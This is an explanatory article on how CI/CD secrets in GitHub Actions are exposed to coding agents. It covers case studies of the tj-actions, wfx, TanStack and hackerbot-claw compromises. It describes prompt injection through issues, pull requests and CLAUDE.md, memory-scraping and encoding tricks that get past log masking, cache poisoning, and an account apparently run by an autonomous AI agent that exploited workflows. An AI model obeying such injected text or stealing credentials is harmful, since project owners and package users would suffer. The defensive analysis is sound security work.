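# CI/CD pipeline secrets exposed to coding agents running in build environments

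## How a build job holds secrets and what an agent in it can reach

A CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline automatically builds, tests and releases software in response to events in the project's repository, the shared store of its code and history. When a developer proposes a change, a machine fetches the code, builds it and runs the tests. When the maintainers make a release, another machine uploads the finished package to a public registry or installs it on a cloud server. Uploading and installing require credentials, such as a key that can push code, a token that can publish a package or a login to a cloud account. The platform that runs the pipeline stores these credentials, called secrets, and passes them to the jobs configured to use them.

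Many projects now run coding agents in their CI/CD pipelines. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, running commands and changing a repository. Maintainers use agents to review proposed changes, sort incoming bug reports and repair failing tests. The machine running the agent may hold the project's secrets, and much of what the agent reads comes from strangers. Whether a stranger can use the agent to steal those secrets depends a good deal on how the platform hands out credentials. Platforms set most of their rules for this before anyone ran language models on build machines.

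### From trigger to release

GitHub Actions, the pipeline service built into the code host GitHub, takes its instructions from files in the repository. A small one, for a JavaScript package that people install from the npm registry, might look like this:

```yaml
name: Test and publish
on:
  pull_request:
  push:
    tags:
      - 'v*'
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
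      - run: npm ci
      - run: npm test
  publish:
    needs: test
    if: github.event_name == 'push'
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - run: npm ci
      - run: npm publish
        env:
          NPM_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.NPM_TOKEN }}
```

The file defines a workflow. Its `on` block lists the triggers, which are the events that start the workflow. This one starts when somebody opens or updates a pull request (a proposed change to the code) or when a maintainer pushes a version tag such as v2.1. The workflow has two jobs, `test` and `publish`, and each job consists of steps. A step either runs a command, like `npm test`, or calls an action, a reusable component that may come from a third party. The action `actions/checkout` copies the repository's files onto the runner, the machine that runs the job. GitHub supplies temporary runners (`ubuntu-latest`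 specifies a Linux machine), and a project can also register its own.

According to *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025), when a trigger fires, GitHub's service schedules the jobs and sends each one, encrypted, to a runner, where a worker process starts the steps in order. Jobs run in parallel unless a `needs` line makes one wait for another. Each job gets its own runner and by default shares no data with other jobs, but the steps within a job share nearly everything, including the files on disk and the job's secrets. In the example, the `publish` job references the npm token and the `test` job doesn't. During the `publish` job, the token is on the same machine as every package that `npm ci` has just installed.

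GitLab, CircleCI and other services use different terms and defaults, but they work in a similar way. A file in the repository specifies what a machine runs when an event occurs, and the platform adds credentials. Attacks that work on one platform can also work on others. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on coding agents in live GitHub workflows, two of which were reproduced on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

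### Where a job keeps its credentials

Owners can store a secret for a whole organisation, for one repository, or for an environment, which is a named deployment target such as "production". According to GitHub's documentation page *Secrets*, GitHub Actions can read a secret only if the workflow file explicitly includes it. Owners can also require a reviewer's approval before any job receives an environment's secrets. Once a job has a credential, code on the runner can find it in several places.

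A build job most often holds a secret in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. The last step of the example receives the npm token this way. Every program that the step launches normally inherits the variable, and one standard command lists all the environment variables.

A workflow can also pass a secret to an action as an input, a named parameter. The secret's exposure then depends on what the action's code does with it, according to GitHub's *Compromised runners*. Coding agents often get their own credentials this way. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines the action for OpenAI's Codex, which has an input for the OpenAI API key billed for model use. If a workflow author instead writes a secret directly into a command, the runner generates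 a shell script containing the value and saves the script to disk.

The runner's own processes also hold secrets in memory. GitHub scrubs the secrets that a workflow does not reference, but it acknowledges that a determined attacker can harvest the referenced ones, along with the job's own token. In March 2026, attackers altered the GitHub actions of Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and planted malware that searched runner memory for secrets (Trent, 2026, *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks*). Attaching the npm token to a single step, as the example does, therefore protects it less than the layout of the file suggests, because code from an earlier step in the same job may still be running or may have changed files that the later step will use.

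GitHub automatically issues every job a temporary credential, the GITHUB_TOKEN, for acting on the repository. The runner exposes it to every step, even where the workflow never passes it on. By default, the checkout step also saves the token on disk so that later Git commands can log in. Isbarov and colleagues found it in the repository's `.git/config` file as a base64-encoded header, which anyone can decode. Version 6 of the checkout action moved the credential to a separate file in the runner's temporary directory, which is outside the project folder but on the same disk. *Audit Rules*, the documentation of the workflow scanner zizmor, advises against saving the token unless a later Git command needs the login.

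A job may also have permission to request a credential that does not exist yet. An OIDC (OpenID Connect) token is a short-lived signed statement of a job's identity, including its repository, workflow and branch. Clouds and package registries exchange the token for temporary access, so the owner no longer has to store a long-lived key. In July 2026, GitHub's *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* put removing long-lived credentials at the top of its advice to projects. The advice is sound, since a key that was never stored cannot leak months later. But a job with permission to request an OIDC token can do so at any time while it runs, and so can an intruder who gets code running with control inside that job, even if no npm token is stored there.

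### What log masking does and does not hide

Each run leaves a log, and anyone with a GitHub account can read the logs of a public repository. The runner therefore masks secrets in the log by replacing them with asterisks. It also masks some sensitive strings that nobody registered as secrets but whose format it recognises. GitHub's *Secrets reference* lists these, including npm tokens, GitHub's own tokens, several kinds of Azure key, database connection strings and JSON Web Tokens, the format that OIDC tokens use. For any other sensitive value, the workflow's author has to tell the runner to treat it as a secret.

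GitHub describes masking as "not a true security boundary". Masking works by matching text, so it misses a secret that a program has encoded, reversed or cut into pieces. For a related reason, GitHub advises against storing structured data as a secret. If the secret is a block of several fields, a log line that prints only one field doesn't match the whole block. The runner can mask only secrets that the current job uses, so a credential from elsewhere may appear unmasked in the output.

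Masking applies only to the log. A secret can also leave the runner in an issue comment, a release file or a request to an outside server. Masking helps when a maintainer accidentally prints a variable while debugging, but it offers very little protection against code written to extract the value. An agent that posts comments as part of its normal work can expose a secret in one without writing anything to the log.

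### What the holder of a credential can change

A secret in a pipeline is mostly a permission to act, so whoever reads it can take the actions it permits. Exposing it therefore does more than breach confidentiality, as leaking a customer list would.

| Credential | What its holder can change | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| GITHUB_TOKEN | Whatever the job's permissions allow: code and releases, published packages, pull requests, issues | Until the job ends |
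| Deploy key with write access | Code and tags in one repository, through Git only | Until the owner removes it |
| npm token | New versions of every package it covers, which other people then install | Until it expires or someone revokes it |
| Cloud role | Servers, storage and data, within the role's policy | Often about an hour when a job obtains it through OIDC |
| Model API key | Nothing in the repository, but each query goes on the owner's bill | Until it expires or someone revokes it |

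The GITHUB_TOKEN, in the first row, varies most. Moazen and colleagues count sixteen kinds of repository content that its permissions govern, and rate the damage each permission could allow. Write access to issues allows little beyond spam. Write access to `contents` lets the holder modify code and insert a backdoor, and write access to `packages` lets them replace what the project has already published. A workflow's author can set these permissions for the whole workflow or for a single job, but not for a single step. If the workflow file declares any permission, those it leaves out are set to none. If it declares nothing, as in the example above, the repository's default applies, which can include write access to most kinds of content.

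The token's short life offers limited protection because, as GitHub notes, an attacker can automate the theft and have a server use the token within fractions of a second.

The Office of the Public Guardian, a British government agency, warns developers that malicious code with exposed cloud role credentials could destroy resources, set up machines for fraud or cryptocurrency mining, or copy out sensitive data. Its *GitHub Actions security process* recommends OIDC roles that work only from particular branches, so that a job testing a pull request cannot reach a production account.

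One credential can also give an attacker the use of another. *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) describes an April 2026 attack on elementary-data, a Python package with a workflow that pasted the text of comments into a shell script. The attacker posted a crafted comment on a pull request, and it ran as code in a job whose token had write access to the repository. The attacker used that token to add a malicious file to the code and tag the altered version as a new release. The tag started the project's normal release workflow, which uploaded the package to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. The attacker did not need to steal a PyPI credential, because write access to the repository was enough to start the publishing job. The npm registry has offered a partial remedy, staged publishing, since May 2026. If maintainers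 opt in, a new version waits until one of them approves it with a second login factor, so a stolen token alone is not enough to release it.

### Which triggers hand out secrets

Strangers can propose changes to a public project. A contributor makes a fork, which is a copy of the repository that they control, edits it, and opens a pull request. The `test` job in the example must then run the contributor's code to test it. By default, when a pull request from a fork starts a workflow through the `pull_request` trigger, GitHub gives that workflow a read-only token and no repository secrets. A hostile contributor who rewrites the test script to print every variable on the machine will therefore find nothing that can change the project. Pull requests from a branch inside the repository do get secrets, since their authors already have write access.

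CircleCI has one setting that allows builds of pull requests from forks and another that passes secrets to those builds. CircleCI's *Security advisory* warns that if a project has turned both on, anyone who opens a pull request from a fork can read every secret in the project's environment. The fork supplies the pipeline's configuration as well as the code.

GitHub's exception is `pull_request_target`, a trigger that looks almost identical to `pull_request` in a workflow file but runs with the base repository's secrets. GitHub announced in *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) that it would block the trigger by default in public repositories.

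The fork rule does not cover issues and comments. When a stranger opens an issue or leaves a comment, a workflow triggered by that event can use the repository's secrets, and its token can have write permission. This is allowed because such a workflow ordinarily runs the maintainers' own code from the default branch, the main line of the project, and the stranger supplies only text. For example, a script that thanks people for their first bug report does the same thing whatever the report contains. This became unsafe when workflow authors let the text run as code, as at elementary-data, or when a comment such as "run the tests" caused the workflow to fetch and execute an unreviewed pull request. Those were mistakes in particular workflow files that a careful author could avoid.

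Workflows on the default branch also share a cache of downloaded dependencies and other files, which saves fetching them again. GitHub's *Dependency caching* explains that runs on other branches use this cache when their own branch has no match. Before June 2026, even a workflow that outsiders could start could write to the cache, so an attacker could plant altered files for a later release job to load. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes how the company blocked this attack.

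### What a coding agent adds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a ready-made action that runs their coding agent as a step, and the practice is common. Isbarov and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, GitHub's code search returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to the Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to the Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to the Gemini CLI Action. A project with several such files is counted more than once, and many of the workflows may respond only to trusted maintainers. Wang and colleagues call a workflow that includes an agent step an agentic workflow, whether the step uses an action or a direct command.

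A workflow might use a coding agent to sort bug reports. When a stranger opens an issue, the `issues` trigger starts a job. The workflow copies the issue's title and body into the prompt, alongside the maintainers' instruction to choose a suitable label. The model's output then determines what the agent does next, such as searching the code, running a command or posting a reply. These actions run on the runner and may inherit the job's files, token permissions and other credentials. A later step may also act on the model's answer, such as by applying the labels it names.

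An agent chooses its commands partly based on what an outsider wrote in the issue, whereas an ordinary script runs the same commands for every issue. Giving secrets to issue and comment workflows was justified on the grounds that an outsider's text could do no harm as long as the script handled it properly. That justification doesn't hold for an agent. The rule that withholds secrets from fork pull requests doesn't help either, because it depends only on where code comes from.

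Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in material that a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, in which a website treats a visitor's input as a database command. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, attributes the weakness to how language models take in text. The operator's instructions and the outsider's words end up in one sequence of tokens, the units a model processes, and the model cannot reliably tell from their origin which ones to follow. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the user, rather than a third party, persuades a model to break its own rules.

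A third party can place instructions for the agent in issue text, pull request descriptions, comments or the code under review. Instructions can also go in configuration files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent loads as guidance from its operator.

Willison is sceptical of products that promise to filter such text. Vendors advertise that they catch 95 per cent of attacks, which he argues is a failing grade in web security. The objection has particular force for a public repository, where an attacker whose attempt fails can open another issue. Isbarov and colleagues observe that the leading models increasingly resist instructions planted in an issue or pull request description. That makes each attempt less likely to work, but the agent can still reach the credentials.

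Since no filter is certain, Willison focuses on what the agent can reach. He argues that theft becomes easy when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". A sorting job like the one above can easily have all three. Its secrets are the private data, the issue is the untrusted content, and the network can provide the way out. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) acknowledged in *What's coming to our GitHub Actions 2026 security roadmap* that the runners it hosts do not restrict outbound network traffic. By July it had a network firewall in technical preview that recorded this traffic but did not yet block it. Even if the network were blocked, the agent could still send data out in the comments it posts as part of its job, which anyone can read.

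This kind of theft requires an agent that reads strangers' text, can communicate externally, and has access to private data. Removing any one of the three would stop it, but each option has a drawback. A maintainer could approve every run before the agent sees a stranger's text. Isbarov and colleagues accept that withholding approval prevents all the attacks they tried, but the contribution then gets no automatic review. Cutting off communication would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to answer people. Giving each job only the secrets it needs is less disruptive, but it rarely removes them all. The job has a GITHUB_TOKEN whatever its author does, and the agent needs a model API key unless a process outside its reach makes the model calls for it.

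The trifecta also describes only theft. An agent whose token can write to the repository can do damage without sending a secret anywhere. A successful injection could make it approve a malicious pull request or alter the build configuration. This attack requires an agent that reads untrusted text and has write permission. Blocking all outbound traffic to unknown servers would not stop it, because the change goes to GitHub itself.

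## The tj-actions/changed-files compromise, March 2025

In March 2025, an attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub Action used by more than 23,000 repositories, so that it printed pipeline secrets in build logs. No coding agent was involved, but the attack is relevant to agents because it showed how much any code running in a build job can access.

The tj-actions/changed-files action lists the files that a pull request or commit has changed. A workflow can use the list to skip documentation checks, for example, when the documentation hasn't changed. Workflows usually refer to an action by a version tag, such as `v39`. A tag is a label pointing to one commit (a saved state of the code), and anyone with write access to the action's repository can move it. OSV's *CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the tags from v1 to v45.0.7 as affected on 14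 and 15 March. Workflows that had used the same version for years fetched the attacker's code the next time they ran, although nobody had edited their files.

### From SpotBugs to Coinbase

Gil, Hahami and colleagues, in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, traced the attack to a workaround from November 2024. A maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool that finds bugs in Java code, was having trouble with a workflow and added a personal access token to it. Such a token gives whoever holds it the owner's access, often to several repositories. The workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger, so it had access to secrets even when a stranger opened the pull request. Eight days later, the attacker opened a pull request that altered a build script, and the altered script leaked the token.

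The attacker apparently did not use the token for three months. On 11 March 2025, they used it to invite a throwaway account into SpotBugs' main repository. Two minutes later, that account pushed a branch containing a new workflow and deleted the branch within a second. The push still started the workflow, which collected the repository's secrets, encrypted them so that only the attacker could read them, and saved them for download. The secrets included the personal access token of another maintainer, who also worked on reviewdog, a project that makes code-review tools.

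That evening, the attacker used the reviewdog maintainer's token to point the `v1` tag of the reviewdog/action-setup action to malicious code, then moved the tag back less than two hours later. In the meantime, the changed-files project ran one of its own workflows, which used a linting action (one that checks code for common mistakes) that in turn used reviewdog/action-setup. The malicious code took a token from the project's bot account, which had write access to tj-actions/changed-files.

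Before the wider attack, the attacker targeted agentkit, an open-source toolkit from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for building AI agents that make blockchain transactions. Agentkit had started using changed-files on 7 March, and the attacker prepared a version of changed-files with code written specifically for its repository. At 15:10 UTC on 14 March, agentkit's workflow ran that version and leaked a token with write access. An outside researcher warned Coinbase, and a maintainer removed the workflow at 16:37. Coinbase told Gil and colleagues that the attack had done no damage.

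Twenty minutes later, the attacker redirected all the tags of changed-files. Esler (2025) counted 361 of them in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*. Gil and colleagues list among their open questions why someone who had been so careful to hide then did something so conspicuous.

The first two stolen tokens each gave access to a repository other than the one that leaked it. A GITHUB_TOKEN works only in its own repository, so the attacker could not have used one to get from SpotBugs to reviewdog. The tj-actions maintainers seem to have recognized the risk of tokens that work across repositories. SC Media reports that they revoked the bot's token and decided to stop using personal access tokens in all their projects.

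### Reading the runner's memory

The code in the redirected tags downloaded a script and ran it on the runner. *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025) explains that the script searched the memory of the runner's worker process for values marked as secret, encoded them twice, and printed the result in the log. Because the values were encoded, masking did not hide them. The script ran with administrator rights, which GitHub's own Linux runners grant to any step that requests them. It could find secrets that the workflow's author had never passed to changed-files.

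Sharma's company, StepSecurity, makes a tool that monitors network traffic from build machines. The tool detected the attack when a build machine contacted an address that its workflow did not normally use. GitHub took the action down at about 14:00 UTC on 15 March and restored a clean copy eight hours later. The existing logs stayed up until their owners deleted them, and anyone could read those on public repositories. Sharma found no evidence that the code had also sent the secrets to a remote server.

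### How many repositories leaked secrets

More than 23,000 repositories used the action, but a repository was at risk only if it ran the action during the attack, which lasted about 22 hours, and fetched it by one of the altered tags. SC Media mistakenly reported the 23,000 figure as the number of repositories that had their secrets leaked.

The security company Endor Labs looked for actual leaks. According to Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories*, it found 5,416 repositories that referred to the action, 614 that ran it during the attack, and 218 (less than one per cent of the headline number) that printed secrets in their logs.

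GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, counted workflow runs instead of repositories and found 1,104 during the attack. Of these, 276 showed signs of the malicious code. Its count may be low because owners had already deleted the logs of 256 runs. Outside researchers could examine only public repositories. Private ones may have leaked secrets too, but only people with access to those repositories could have read the logs.

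Most of the leaked secrets soon became useless. Of the 603 that GitGuardian found, 466 (77 per cent) were temporary GitHub tokens. The rest included AWS keys, Docker Hub credentials and personal access tokens. GitGuardian tested the leaked secrets and could confirm only one per cent as still valid.

Raywood's *Breached GitHub Data May Only be Short-Lived Access Tokens* quotes Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, who pointed out that an attacker has to use a leaked GITHUB_TOKEN while the workflow is still running. Malicious code can gain time by pausing the job, but Plate had not seen that happen in this attack. The tokens' short life helped a good deal here, mainly because the attacker had chosen a slow way to collect them.

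### What carries over to an agent with a shell

The theft of the bot's token is probably the closest parallel to what an agent could do. An action that installs a code-review tool has no obvious need for a credential that can rewrite the whole project, but it got one because the action and the credential were in the same job. GitHub isolates jobs from each other but not the steps within a job.

An agent that can run shell commands has much the same access as the malicious action, because its commands run on the same machine as the job's other steps and, unless the workflow's author has restricted them, with the same rights. If an outsider's text leads the agent to run a memory-reading script, the script could find a cloud key that the author had passed only to the deployment step. Leaving the key out of the agent's prompt and environment variables would not prevent this, but moving the deployment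 to a separate job would, as long as the agent's job never receives the key.

The 2025 attacker, though, had to steal a series of tokens to get write access to an action that other projects trusted. A stranger may only need to open an issue to attack an agent that sorts bug reports. But this attack is less reliable, because the model may not follow the instructions in the issue, whereas malicious code in an action does the same thing every time it runs.

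Moving the tags of one action also let the attacker reach thousands of projects at once, including workflows that only maintainers could start. By contrast, an instruction planted in an issue normally reaches the agents of one repository, and only if a workflow there gives them the issue to read.

How much an agent can take also depends on its tools. An agent that can read files and post comments, but not run commands, would have trouble searching another process's memory, though it might still find a token saved on disk. Removing administrator rights makes that memory much harder to read, even for an agent with a shell. Workflow authors can set these limits for an agent, but an ordinary third-party action usually runs without them.

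### What pinning an action prevents

After the attack, Sharma, GitGuardian, and Gil and colleagues advised projects to pin their actions, which means referring to each action by the full hash of a commit instead of a tag like `v39`. Git computes this 40-character hash from the commit's contents and history, so changing the code produces a different hash. A pinned workflow therefore keeps fetching the same code even if someone moves every tag.

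Endor Labs found that some repositories ran changed-files during the March 2025 attack without leaking anything because they had pinned it to a commit hash. Only 30 per cent of the workflow changes that GitGuardian examined referred to the action this way. Attackers redirected release tags again a year later to compromise Trivy's action, and CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* found that they had redirected 76 of its 77 tags.

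Pinning an action to a commit hash does not fully protect against this kind of attack, because the pinned action may call others by tag. The changed-files project used a linting action that called reviewdog/action-setup by its `v1` tag, so pinning only the linting action would not have kept out the malicious code. A hash also does not prove that a project's maintainers approved the commit. GitHub makes commits from a fork accessible through the original repository, and the attacker used this to point reviewdog's tag to code from a fork. A maintainer who updates a pin without checking the new commit could pin malicious code.

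The larger problem for agents is that an attack can succeed even when the action is entirely trustworthy. A maintainer might review a vendor's agent action and pin it to the reviewed commit. When a stranger opens an issue, the action passes the text to a model, as the reviewed code specifies. Any hostile text arrives only when the workflow runs, so the commit hash does not cover it. Pinning is still worthwhile because someone could hijack the action's tags too, but it does not prevent prompt injection.

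### The wfx campaign of November 2026

By late 2026, attackers were stealing pipeline secrets without going through a third-party action. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign, active since September, that used stolen GitHub tokens to add a new workflow to every repository each token could reach. The workflow tried to print the repository's secrets in its log, as the compromised tj-actions code had in 2025. A program then downloaded the log and deleted the run seconds later, so the attacker no longer had to search through public logs. The attack succeeded in some private repositories, but a recent GitHub control blocked it in public ones.

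A larger campaign, known as wfx after the attacker's name for the malware, began on 10 November. The security company Aikido counted 4,837 hijacked accounts that had opened pull requests in 61,764 repositories (Zorz, 2026, *Check your GitHub repos*). More than 10,000 of these pull requests went to repositories that the hijacked account did not own but could write to as a collaborator or organisation member.

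Zorz writes that the attacker pushed the secret stealer into tens of thousands of repositories. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom*, which draws on more than 100 of the attacker's commits, puts the number in the thousands and describes the pull requests as harmless probes to test what each stolen token could change. The stealer ran in at least 1,806 repositories according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026), and in at least 1,835 according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. The lower figure is about eight times the 218 repositories that Endor Labs found in 2025.

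With a valid token, the attacker could add the stealer to a project's own workflow, or to a script the workflow already ran, without exploiting a flaw in GitHub Actions. They then reversed the change and deleted the record of the run, usually within a minute. Investigators have not established how the attacker obtained the tokens. Pinning third-party actions would not have stopped this, because the malicious code was in the victim's own repository.

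Like the altered changed-files, the stealer collected secrets from the runner's memory, but it then sent them directly to the attacker's servers. Newer versions used the messaging service Telegram instead, so blocking the known server addresses no longer stopped the theft. The stealer also used the cloud credentials it found to create long-lived AWS keys and to change who could log in to the victim's AWS and Azure accounts. Some of those changes remain even after the victim replaces every stolen secret. A credential that expires within the hour therefore offers less protection than it did in 2025 if its permissions allow the holder to create a longer-lasting one.

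The stealer also searched for credentials for AI services and coding tools, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Copilot. Jobs that run coding agents often have access to these credentials.

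## pull_request_target and the TanStack compromise, May 2026

The wfx attacker needed stolen tokens to get started, but an attacker may need only a GitHub account if a project has a badly configured workflow. The `pull_request_target` trigger makes this mistake easy. In May 2026, it helped someone publish malware as TanStack, a family of popular JavaScript libraries for building web applications, without stealing an npm token.

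### What the trigger is for

GitHub withholds secrets and write access from fork pull requests because the `pull_request` trigger runs the pull request's version of the workflow file, which the contributor can edit. This restriction also blocks harmless workflows that need write access to the repository, such as those that label or comment on pull requests. GitHub (2021) presented `pull_request_target` as the solution.

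This trigger takes the workflow file from the project's default branch. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, a checkout step that doesn't specify a version also fetches the default branch, so a stranger can start the workflow but cannot choose the code it runs. GitHub therefore considers it safe to provide secrets and a token with write access. This workflow uses the trigger as intended:

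```yaml
# Safe: adds labels and never fetches the contributor's code
on: pull_request_target
jobs:
  label:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read
      pull-requests: write
    steps:
      - uses: actions/labeler@v6
```

This one does not:

```yaml
# Unsafe: fetches the contributor's code and runs it
on: pull_request_target
jobs:
  run-tests:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
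    steps:
      - name: Fetch the contribution
        uses: actions/checkout@v6
        with:
          ref: ${{ github.event.pull_request.head.sha }}
      - run: npm test
```

The `ref` line makes the checkout step fetch the contributor's commit, but not run it. `npm test` then looks up the test command in a file the contributor may have edited and runs it on a machine that holds the job's token and any secrets the job uses. Security researchers call this a "pwn request" ("pwn" is slang for taking over a computer).

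Developers often write the unsafe version because their tests need a credential, such as a login to a private package registry. If the tests don't need one, changing the trigger to `pull_request` removes the problem. Fiedler and Larson, who have helped several projects after attacks, don't think the maintainers were careless, because the trigger looks harmless and a single line can make it unsafe. The monitoring company Datadog found that 38 per cent of organisations had a workflow with either a dangerous trigger or a script-injection flaw.

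### How the attacker reached TanStack's release job

The attacker opened pull request 7378 in TanStack's router repository, according to *TanStack Compromised* (Carta, 2026). Appwrite, a developer tools company, explains that the attacker used force-pushes, which overwrite a branch's history, to make a malicious commit the latest one in the pull request. A `pull_request_target` workflow then ran the attacker's code in the context of TanStack's own repository, without anyone having to merge the pull request.

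The attacker's code ran in this workflow, which did not publish packages, and planted altered files in the cache that workflows on the default branch share. TanStack's release workflow later loaded those files as though a trusted run had saved them.

The release job had permission to request an OIDC token for publishing to npm. According to GitLab's vulnerability database, the attacker extracted this token from the runner process's memory. Appwrite adds that the malicious code ran during the workflow's test or cleanup phase and uploaded packages directly to npm, bypassing the maintainers' publishing step.

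The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two per package, within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). TanStack's post-mortem, reposted in traeai's *Postmortem*, confirms that the attacker stole no npm tokens.

The malware stole credentials from machines that installed the packages. Affected users had to replace their keys for cloud accounts, GitHub, npm and SSH, among others. Carta counted more than 47 compromised packages, including some from the automation company UiPath. The same day, the malware also reached the monitoring software company Grafana Labs, which later published a review of what it calls a ransom incident. The security firm Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users.

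Attackers had used these techniques before. Fiedler and Larson describe a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition, in which the attacker also got in through a `pull_request_target` workflow and poisoned the build cache to release malware. Carta writes that a detection tool called Depi had mapped the whole TanStack attack path weeks before the attack. Anyone can read a public project's workflow files, so an attacker could have looked for the same weakness.

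### Publishing without a stored token

TanStack's pipeline already followed two common pieces of advice. It published through OIDC instead of a long-lived npm token, and it handled outside contributors' pull requests in a different workflow from its releases. Giving each job only the secrets it needed would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker's code didn't need any secrets to leave files where the release job would find them.

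Setting every visible GITHUB_TOKEN permission to read-only wouldn't have helped either, because runners use a separate token for the cache. Until June 2026, as GitHub acknowledges, that token allowed cache writes no matter which event had started the workflow.

OIDC limited what the attacker could steal, because there was no long-lived npm token to keep and use weeks later. But the attacker's code was running inside a job that could request permission to publish, and six minutes was enough time to publish.

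The malicious packages also had valid provenance records, which are signed statements identifying the repository and workflow that produced a package. These records were accurate, since the packages had come from TanStack's release workflow, but they could not show that the workflow had loaded a stranger's files. Provenance is more useful against an attacker who steals a token and uploads a package from their own computer, because that package would lack a record linking it to the project's workflow.

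A release job that did not use the shared cache would not have loaded the planted files. Staged publishing, which npm introduced the same month, could also have stopped the release if the maintainer responsible for approving it had noticed a problem.

### Why agent reviewers use the trigger

A coding agent that reviews pull requests needs an API key, stored as a secret, to call its model. When a pull request comes from a fork, a workflow triggered by `pull_request` gets no secrets, so the agent cannot call the model. The workflow's token is also read-only, so the agent could not post a review. Changing the trigger to `pull_request_target` solves both problems, and maintainers have a reason to do it because they probably want the most help with code from people they don't know.

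GitHub's documentation warns that the contributor's code must be "only ever inspected as data and never executed" in such a workflow. This is easy to check for a script that adds labels but harder for a review agent, even though the agent's job is to read code. An agent with a shell may decide to run the tests to see whether a change works. That would execute the contributor's code, as in the unsafe example above, even though no line in the workflow file runs the tests.

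GitHub also warns that configuration files and dependencies can run an attacker's code without an obvious build step. If the workflow checks out the contributor's version of the project and then runs an agent, the contributor may have written the CLAUDE.md file that the agent takes as its instructions.

For more complex workflows, GitHub suggests keeping the contributor's code away from the secrets. One job can run the code without secrets and save the result, and a second workflow can then use a secret to post it. This works well for a test coverage report, because measuring coverage usually takes no credentials. It doesn't work so well for an agent, which needs to call a model while it reads the contribution. Unless something outside the job makes the model calls, the job holds both the API key and the contributor's text.

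A maintainer can reduce the danger by leaving the default branch checked out, passing the proposed changes to the agent as text, and not giving it a shell. The contributor's code then cannot run. The text may still contain a prompt injection, so the agent's remaining tools and the token's permissions matter. GitHub recommends restricting permissions and secrets in every `pull_request_target` workflow, including those that never fetch a contributor's code.

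### The hackerbot-claw attacks

In late February 2026, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw attacked workflows with these and similar mistakes. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to InfoQ (2026). StepSecurity, which analysed the attacks first-hand, found that the account's README described an index of 9 vulnerability classes, divided into 47 patterns, which it used to scan projects and try exploits. An advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation, published on Openwall (2026), also called the campaign autonomous, but the claim about the model rests on the account's own description.

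The account ran code in five of the seven repositories it targeted. StepSecurity found that the account used a `pull_request_target` workflow to steal a token from awesome-go, a popular list of software written in Go. Orca Security dates that attack to 28 February and lists another on the same day, which used the same trigger against the security scanner Trivy.

The attack on Trivy seems to have had the most serious consequences. Fiedler and Larson report that StepSecurity traced Trivy's compromise in March to a `pull_request_target` workflow that an attacker had exploited three weeks earlier. That timing fits the hackerbot-claw attack. The compromised Trivy then exposed an API token, and malicious releases of the Python packages LiteLLM and Telnyx followed.

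One of the seven targets, ambient-code/platform, had a workflow that used Claude. The attacker tried prompt injection there, and Orca lists the attempt as detected and blocked. One failed attempt is weak evidence that such workflows are safe, and something other than the model may have stopped it. Still, the attacker had much more success with ordinary scripts, which involved no model.

### GitHub's changes to the trigger

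GitHub began restricting `pull_request_target` on 8 December 2025. The workflow file now always comes from the default branch, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). Before then, a contributor could open a pull request against any branch, and the trigger would use that branch's copy of the workflow file. A maintainer could fix a vulnerable workflow on the default branch and remain exposed because an old branch still had the vulnerable copy.

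The same update changed how GitHub decides whether a pull request's job may use an environment's secrets. GitHub now checks the reference the job runs from, rather than the contributor's branch. Neither change would help a project with an unsafe workflow on its default branch.

In June 2026, GitHub addressed the unsafe pattern in version 7 of its checkout action (GitHub, 2026). This version blocks fetching a fork's pull request code in `pull_request_target` workflows and in workflows that start after a pull request's workflow has finished. The newsletter Main Branch reports that GitHub extended the protection to older supported versions on 20 July, so the unsafe example above should now fail at its checkout step.

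Workflows that refer to the action by a major version tag, such as `v4`, got this protection automatically. If a workflow pins the action to a commit hash, its maintainers have to update the pin to get the protection, because pinning blocks security fixes as well as malicious changes.

The new check also covers only the checkout action, so a script or an agent with a shell can still fetch a contributor's code with Git or GitHub's command-line tool. The check doesn't apply to workflows triggered by comments, either. Users who need the old behaviour can turn the check off with `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`, a setting GitHub named so that code reviewers would notice it.

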